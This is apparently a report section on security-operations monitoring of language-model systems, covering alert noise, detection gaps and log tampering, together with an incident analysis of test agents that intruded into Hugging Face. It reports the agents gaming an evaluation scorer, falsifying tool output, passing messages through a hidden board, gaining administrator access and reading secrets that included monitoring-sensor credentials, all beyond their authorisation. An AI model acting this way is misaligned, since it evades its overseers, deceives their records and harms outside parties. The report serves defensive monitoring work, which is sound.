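In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reported that practitioners complain of too many uncorrelated alerts, too many unconnected tools and too little context. The main survey had 444 respondents, about 150 of whom also answered a more detailed set of questions, and SANS surveyed 69 senior security executives separately (SANS, 2026). In the main survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow.

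Elastic and Horizon3.ai distribute the two SOC surveys, and Rapid7 distributes the one on detection and response. All three are security vendors that gain if readers decide their SOC needs better tools. The respondents described their own workplaces, and nobody checked their answers against alert logs.

Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The system Alshammari and Alsaleh tested would add about 1,100 alerts a day from a single application.

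Analysts who read an alert can still misjudge it or fail to identify its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked each of 12 analysts in one European SOC to judge six of its real cases as true or false alarms and explain why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted which analysts would explain the cases correctly.

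An analyst acts as another detector, with a recall and a false positive rate. If analysts made the right call on 83% of both true and false alerts, they would confirm about 7 of the 8 real alerts each day and wrongly escalate about 187 of the 1,099 false ones. Fewer than 4% of the escalated cases would be real. This calculation is rough, because Moosmann and colleagues studied only six cases and don't claim their results apply to other SOCs.

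The poor explanations may cause more trouble in the long run. An analyst who dismisses an alert for the wrong reason can't tell the engineers how to fix the rule, so the rule will keep producing false alarms.

### Noise particular to language models

Some causes of false alarms are specific to language-model applications, or at least much more common there.

| Cause | What the SOC sees | What identifies it |
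|---|---|---|
| Model update | More refusals, or higher scores, for everyone at once | Model version in the event |
| New prompt template | A jump in token counts | Prompt version in the event |
| Staff testing | Genuine attack text from a colleague | A named test account, or a schedule of tests |
| Several layers flagging one request | Four alerts about one PDF | Trace identifier and document hash |

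A small change in the model can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the model refuses 2% of harmless requests, and a rule fires when a session of 20 requests has two or more refusals. If refusals are independent, about 6% of harmless sessions set off the rule. An update that raises the refusal rate to 5% would hardly be noticed by most users, but it raises the share of harmless sessions that set off the rule to 26%.

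Alshammari and Alsaleh recommend recalibrating after known changes and comparing harmless traffic with its historical baseline once a month. If refusals, token counts or latency stay more than 10% from the baseline, the model's behaviour may have changed. A monthly check alone could leave the SOC with four weeks of extra alarms, so it is best kept for detecting updates that the provider doesn't announce.

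Staff testing is awkward to handle because the classifier ought to flag a known injection even when a developer pastes it into the assistant just to see what happens. In a similar case that Moosmann and colleagues used, a scheduled vulnerability scan by the SOC's own server set off 15 alerts from 2,034 events in four hours. Anyone who looked up the server in the asset database could easily resolve the case. A list of test accounts and times would let analysts recognize staff tests of the assistant just as easily, provided the SIEM still records the events in case someone steals a test account.

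Duplicate alerts waste time and can be mistaken for independent evidence. A classifier may score the supplier's PDF three times in one request because each model call resends it. Three alerts from the same classifier on the same text are one piece of evidence. If the SIEM sets severity by counting alerts, a harmless PDF in a long conversation will move to the top of the queue.

### Remedies and what they cost

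The easiest remedy is to let weak detectors record their scores without raising alerts. A correlation rule can then combine them, for instance by multiplying the *r*/*f* ratios of the signals that fired. At a base rate of one attack in 1,000, the product has to reach about 1,000 before an alert is as likely to be real as false. Three independent signals with a ratio of 10 each would be enough. If the signals tend to be wrong in the same cases, the product has to be higher, because multiplying their ratios counts some of the same evidence twice. If only one weak detector fires during an attack, the rule will not raise an alert, and staff will find the attack only by searching the logs.

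Grouping alerts by session removes duplicates and shows the analyst the whole conversation. Grouping helps less when the false positive rate is high. If 10,000 queries come from 1,000 sessions of ten and a detector independently flags 11% of harmless queries, about 69% of the sessions will contain at least one false alarm. The analyst then has nearly 700 groups to read instead of 1,100 alerts, and may miss a real attack near the bottom of a group by closing it after the first two entries.

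A filter that takes little compute can also select which events get a slower check, as probes do at the model layer. The final alert then requires both detectors to fire. This has the usual effect of lowering recall, because the slower detector never checks attacks that the filter misses.

In the SIEM experiment, by contrast, the keyword filter was meant to remove obvious attacks. Alshammari and Alsaleh say this cut the work for later layers by about 40%. That reduction depends on their test mix, in which the filter flagged 492 of 1,100 prompts. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, the filter would flag only about 3% of the traffic, and nearly all of the flagged queries would be harmless.

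Calibrating thresholds on the company's own harmless traffic takes ongoing work. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations that run their own SIEM to expect to need several full-time staff to configure and maintain it. It also says that too many false positives are a more common problem than rules that fire too rarely, because security teams prefer to collect too much.

Engineers can sensibly set the threshold by starting from the number of alerts that analysts have time to read. If the SOC can spare five hours a day for the assistant, it can review 20 alerts at 15 minutes each. With about 10,000 harmless queries a day, that allows a false positive rate of 0.2%. Recall will fall at that threshold, perhaps by a lot. If it fell from 0.81 to 0.4, analysts would get about 4 real alerts among 24, where before they had 8 among 1,107. The system would flag half as many attacks, but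 the company would probably stop more of them, because someone would read every alert.

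## Attacks that are missed or found late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI system that the company could not yet identify. According to OpenAI, its security staff had received alerts in June and early July about agents in the same evaluation, but did not find the connection to the intrusion until 20 July.

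These were a developer's own agents in an internal test, so the case is evidence about delay and gaps in coverage, and it doesn't measure how accurate a company's SIEM rules are.

An attack can escape a SOC for four reasons. The table applies each to the supplier's PDF.

| Reason | How it could happen | What might still reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No event recorded | The clerk gives the quotation and the price list to an AI tool that sends no logs | Another system's logs |
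| The event looked ordinary | The classifier gives the PDF 0.31, and no rule covers the email | A better detector, run over the stored text |
| Related events never joined | The assistant saves the instructions to memory and sends the email the next day | A search by user or document hash |
| The record is false | The assistant's log shows no email | The mail server's log |

A company that kept its logs may find an attack months later by searching them again, but only if they recorded the attack.

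### No event recorded

Staff can create this gap without meaning to. The 2025 workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described employees who have an approved AI tool but still use a personal account for some questions. One problem participants named was "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. Rao and colleagues sorted these remarks by theme and did not measure how many attacks were missed because of each problem.

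If the clerk used an AI tool on her own phone, the company might only know that she had downloaded the price list, which she does most weeks.

Model calls that bypass the gateway are easier to find because the provider still charges for them. If the provider bills the company for 1 billion tokens in September and the gateway recorded 900 million, about a tenth of the traffic took another route, unless the two count tokens differently. This comparison can reveal a forgotten application that runs all day, but not a single theft of a few thousand tokens or calls that an employee pays for personally.

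A company using a hosted product gets only the events that the seller's software records. A defect reported in August 2025 left some of Microsoft 365 Copilot's file accesses out of the audit log. The price-list rule's second condition is the opening of a confidential file. If a company relied on that log and the opening was not recorded, the rule would not have matched, and the SIEM would have raised no alert and shown no sign that an event was missing. Workshop participants complained more generally that they could not see what outside applications did with their data.

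A company can test for such gaps by having the assistant open harmless test files and checking that each access reaches the SIEM. If the log randomly loses 2% of accesses, ten tests have an 18% chance of exposing the fault and 200 tests have a 98% chance. But software faults are seldom random. If a defect affects only one way of opening a file, tests that open files in other ways will never find it, so varying the tests is more important than running many of them.

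### The event looked ordinary

In the May 2026 experiment with SIEM rules and an anomaly detector, 171 of 900 attacks triggered neither. Alshammari and Alsaleh reviewed 30 of these by hand and found that most either resembled legitimate technical questions or produced answers that stayed within the detector's normal range.

They do not explain how they chose the 30 misses they reviewed. Even if they chose at random, a type of attack that accounted for nine of the 171 misses would have had about a 17% chance of being left out of the sample. The review is therefore a reasonable guide only to the most common types of missed attack.

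Some of these attacks may be undetectable from their text. A student and an attacker can ask the same question about how a kind of attack works and differ only in what they do next. Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest adding a classifier trained to recognise intent in cybersecurity requests. That might separate a vague question from a request for working attack code, but it would do little about the supplier's PDF, which contains instructions to find a document and email it, because staff ask the assistant to do that every day.

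They also argue that attackers will struggle to tune their prompts against the anomaly detector without knowing its training data and threshold. This is partly true, but secrecy protects a detector less against an attacker who can try repeatedly and see the results. OpenAI's agents started with a mistaken idea of how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, then spent days experimenting on it together. A public chatbot that blocks some prompts and answers others gives its users the same kind of feedback. The company's supplier gets much less feedback, since a failed attack usually just gets no reply.

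People can also judge a suspicious event to be ordinary. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which software checks many network services to see which respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents, meant to work separately, were leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplies software packages and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

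The alert resembled the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues described, since network scanning is normal in a hacking test. The scanning came from the evaluation, but the evaluation's authorisation did not cover the message board or the route into the network. An analyst at the purchasing company could make the same mistake by tracing a strange email to the assistant and closing the alert because the assistant is an approved tool.

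### Related events never joined

Every correlation rule searches a limited time window. Alshammari and Alsaleh used 60 seconds and suggest that companies might choose anything from 30 to 120. They say their window catches attackers who probe the model with several low-risk questions before the real attempt. Software can send several questions in a minute, but a person who reads each answer and thinks about the next question may send only one, in which case the rule would never have two events to compare.

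Longer windows make slow campaigns easier to detect. Suppose an account normally sends 20 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and someone extracting the model adds five more. If the days are independent, the extra requests over *n* days total 5*n*, while the standard deviation of the total is 10√*n*. The distance from normal is therefore

*z* = 5*n* / (10√*n*) = 0.5√*n*

After one day *z* is 0.5, which is too small to notice, but it reaches 2.7 after 30 days and 5 after 100. A company that deletes informational logs after 90 days cannot use them for the 100-day search, but it can keep daily totals for much longer at almost no cost. A new project that adds five requests a day produces the same result, so somebody still has to find out what the requests are for.

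When an attacker spreads a campaign over many accounts, detecting it depends on knowing which accounts belong together. If 100 accounts each send five extra requests and the company knows which 100 to add together, *z* reaches 5 in a single day. If it can only total all 1,000 of its accounts, *z* is about 1.6. Shared payment details, network addresses or near-identical questions can show which accounts belong together, but colleagues on the same project may share all of these too.

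Sometimes the SIEM can't connect events even though they are close together, because a service has dropped the trace identifier. For example, the company's assistant might hand an email to a queue that sends it five minutes later without the identifier t-5f90. The PDF and the price list would still be in one trace, but the email would belong to none, so the price-list rule would not fire. Engineers can find this fault by counting the tool calls that arrive without a trace identifier. Until they fix it, the rule has to match the email by user and time.

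Many companies have this problem in several places at once. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings by Rao and colleagues, lists fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant wanted a common layer for security monitoring across all model providers. Another said every application computed its metrics differently, so the organisation could not build one monitoring platform for all of them. Identifiers for AI agents are not yet standard either, so when one company's agent passes work to another's, the two agents' logs may share no field.

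Standards would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, because the related events happened at two companies. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account during its investigation.

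Two companies can quickly compare server names and fingerprints of stolen credentials, but comparing full logs is harder. Rao and colleagues cite work explaining that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A company should therefore decide in advance which indicators it can share outside the company during an incident, and with whom.

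### Records that cannot be trusted

An attacker may change a log after the software has written it. One defence is to include in each record a hash of the one before. If *r*ᵢ is a record and *H* a hash function, the software stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If each log record includes the hash of the one before it, changing an old record changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to send the latest hash regularly to a system that the attacker can't reach. The account that writes events to the SIEM should also have no right to edit or delete them.

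None of this helps if the record was false from the start. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents deliberately falsified some tool output in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, apparently as tests. The full report, by the independent organisations Redwood Research and METR (2026), describes all of this as small in scale. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in editing the source of the transcripts.

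OpenAI likewise states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is compatible with the 7%, because the logs could accurately record what an agent's machine returned even if that output was false. A SIEM should check any event from a system under an attacker's control against an outside record, as when the assistant's log is compared with the mail server's.

The agents were mostly trying to get the evaluation's automatic scorer to accept their tasks as properly solved, and Greenblatt found little sign that they meant to deceive people. An intruder hiding from a SOC would have more reason to use the same ability. By 19 July, agents in a later run had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials to interfere with the sensors, but another intruder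 might, so sensor credentials should be kept outside the environment that the sensors monitor.

Attackers can also disable logging. An assistant that normally sends 2,000 events an hour and suddenly sends none has probably failed, but the SIEM should raise an alert either way. An application that sends few events needs a scheduled test event, because an hour without events may be normal.

### Language models that read the logs

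Many SOCs now use a language model to sort alerts, and Hugging Face's experience supports this practice. Its detection system uses one to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals flagged the compromise. Afterwards, the company ran language-model agents over more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Hugging Face estimates that the agents took hours to reconstruct the attack and separate real activity from decoys, work that would usually take days.

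A triage model reads text that the attacker wrote. Like the clerk's assistant, it may follow an injected instruction and dismiss a real alert. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no such attempt.

The safest arrangement is to let the model raise an alert's severity but never lower it or close the alert. This saves analysts little time, though, because they mostly want help closing alerts. A compromise is to set a minimum severity from fields that the attacker can't write. In the supplier's attack, these would be the confidential label from the file store, the new domain and the mail server's acceptance. Together they justify a person's attention whatever the PDF contains, and the model may close only alerts without such evidence.

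Analysts can check a random sample of the alerts the model closed. If they check 5% and the model has wrongly closed ten alerts from one campaign, they have a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The chance is 5% for a single alert, so sampling is a reasonable way to find a model that fails repeatedly but a weak defence against one well-aimed attack.

A triage model can also fail by refusing. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the providers' safety guardrails blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The people investigating could notice these refusals, but in an automated triage system a refusal might arrive as an empty answer, and badly written software could record that as "nothing suspicious".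 The software should send every refused alert to a person, especially since the alerts with the clearest attack text seem most likely to be refused.

### Detection times

Alshammari and Alsaleh reported a mean detection time of 2.3 seconds in their experiment. This is the time from an attack to an alert, so it cannot include the 171 attacks that raised no alert. A detector that caught only the most obvious tenth of attacks might have a shorter mean time. The figure also leaves out the delay between an alert and someone reading it.

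OpenAI's own chronology covers the part that comes after. The times are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
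| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual identity-related activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies matched their evidence |

OpenAI's strongest early response came on 5 July, when it removed the credential that the agents had shared and blocked the flaw they had used. But it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although responders had found the board on 27 June.

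Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair, though those alerts are easier to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The chronology is OpenAI's account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation worked.

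Hugging Face was faster. According to OpenAI's chronology, the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server occurred at 04:38 on 11 July. The agents' last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Laboratory: attack to alert, mean of detected attacks | 2.3 seconds |
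| Hugging Face: first confirmed leak to the agents' last action | 2 days 10 hours |
| OpenAI: port-sweep alert to the first leak at Hugging Face | 14 days |
| OpenAI: first leak at Hugging Face to the alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI: alert of 19 July to the start of the shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These intervals measure different things, and the attack on Hugging Face was far larger than the theft of one price list. Still, a faster classifier would have done little to shorten most of them. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the first leak. It had another on 19 July, and the agents read the 956 secrets and took full control of a server in the five and a half hours before the shutdown began.

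In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. A company whose agents can reach outside websites needs to monitor where they go, because a site's owner may not notice the access or may not know whom to tell.

### Monitoring added after the attack

Both companies worked to shorten the time between an alert and a decision. The intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

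OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, common monitoring across accounts and networks, decoys that should attract only an intruder, and automated tests of whether its controls work. It is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

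The rule about pausing is probably the most useful change for other companies to copy. Participants in the 2025 workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly, and OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on 27 June. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless to let it continue. The purchasing company could apply the same rule to its assistant's mail tool, since staff can send their own email for an hour, but the rule would be a bad one for a system that handles emergency calls.

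OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection of exactly this behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim resembles testing a classifier on its own training data. Its report also gives no false alarm rate for the monitor, so outsiders cannot judge how often staff would be paged for nothing or how long they would keep treating pages as urgent.
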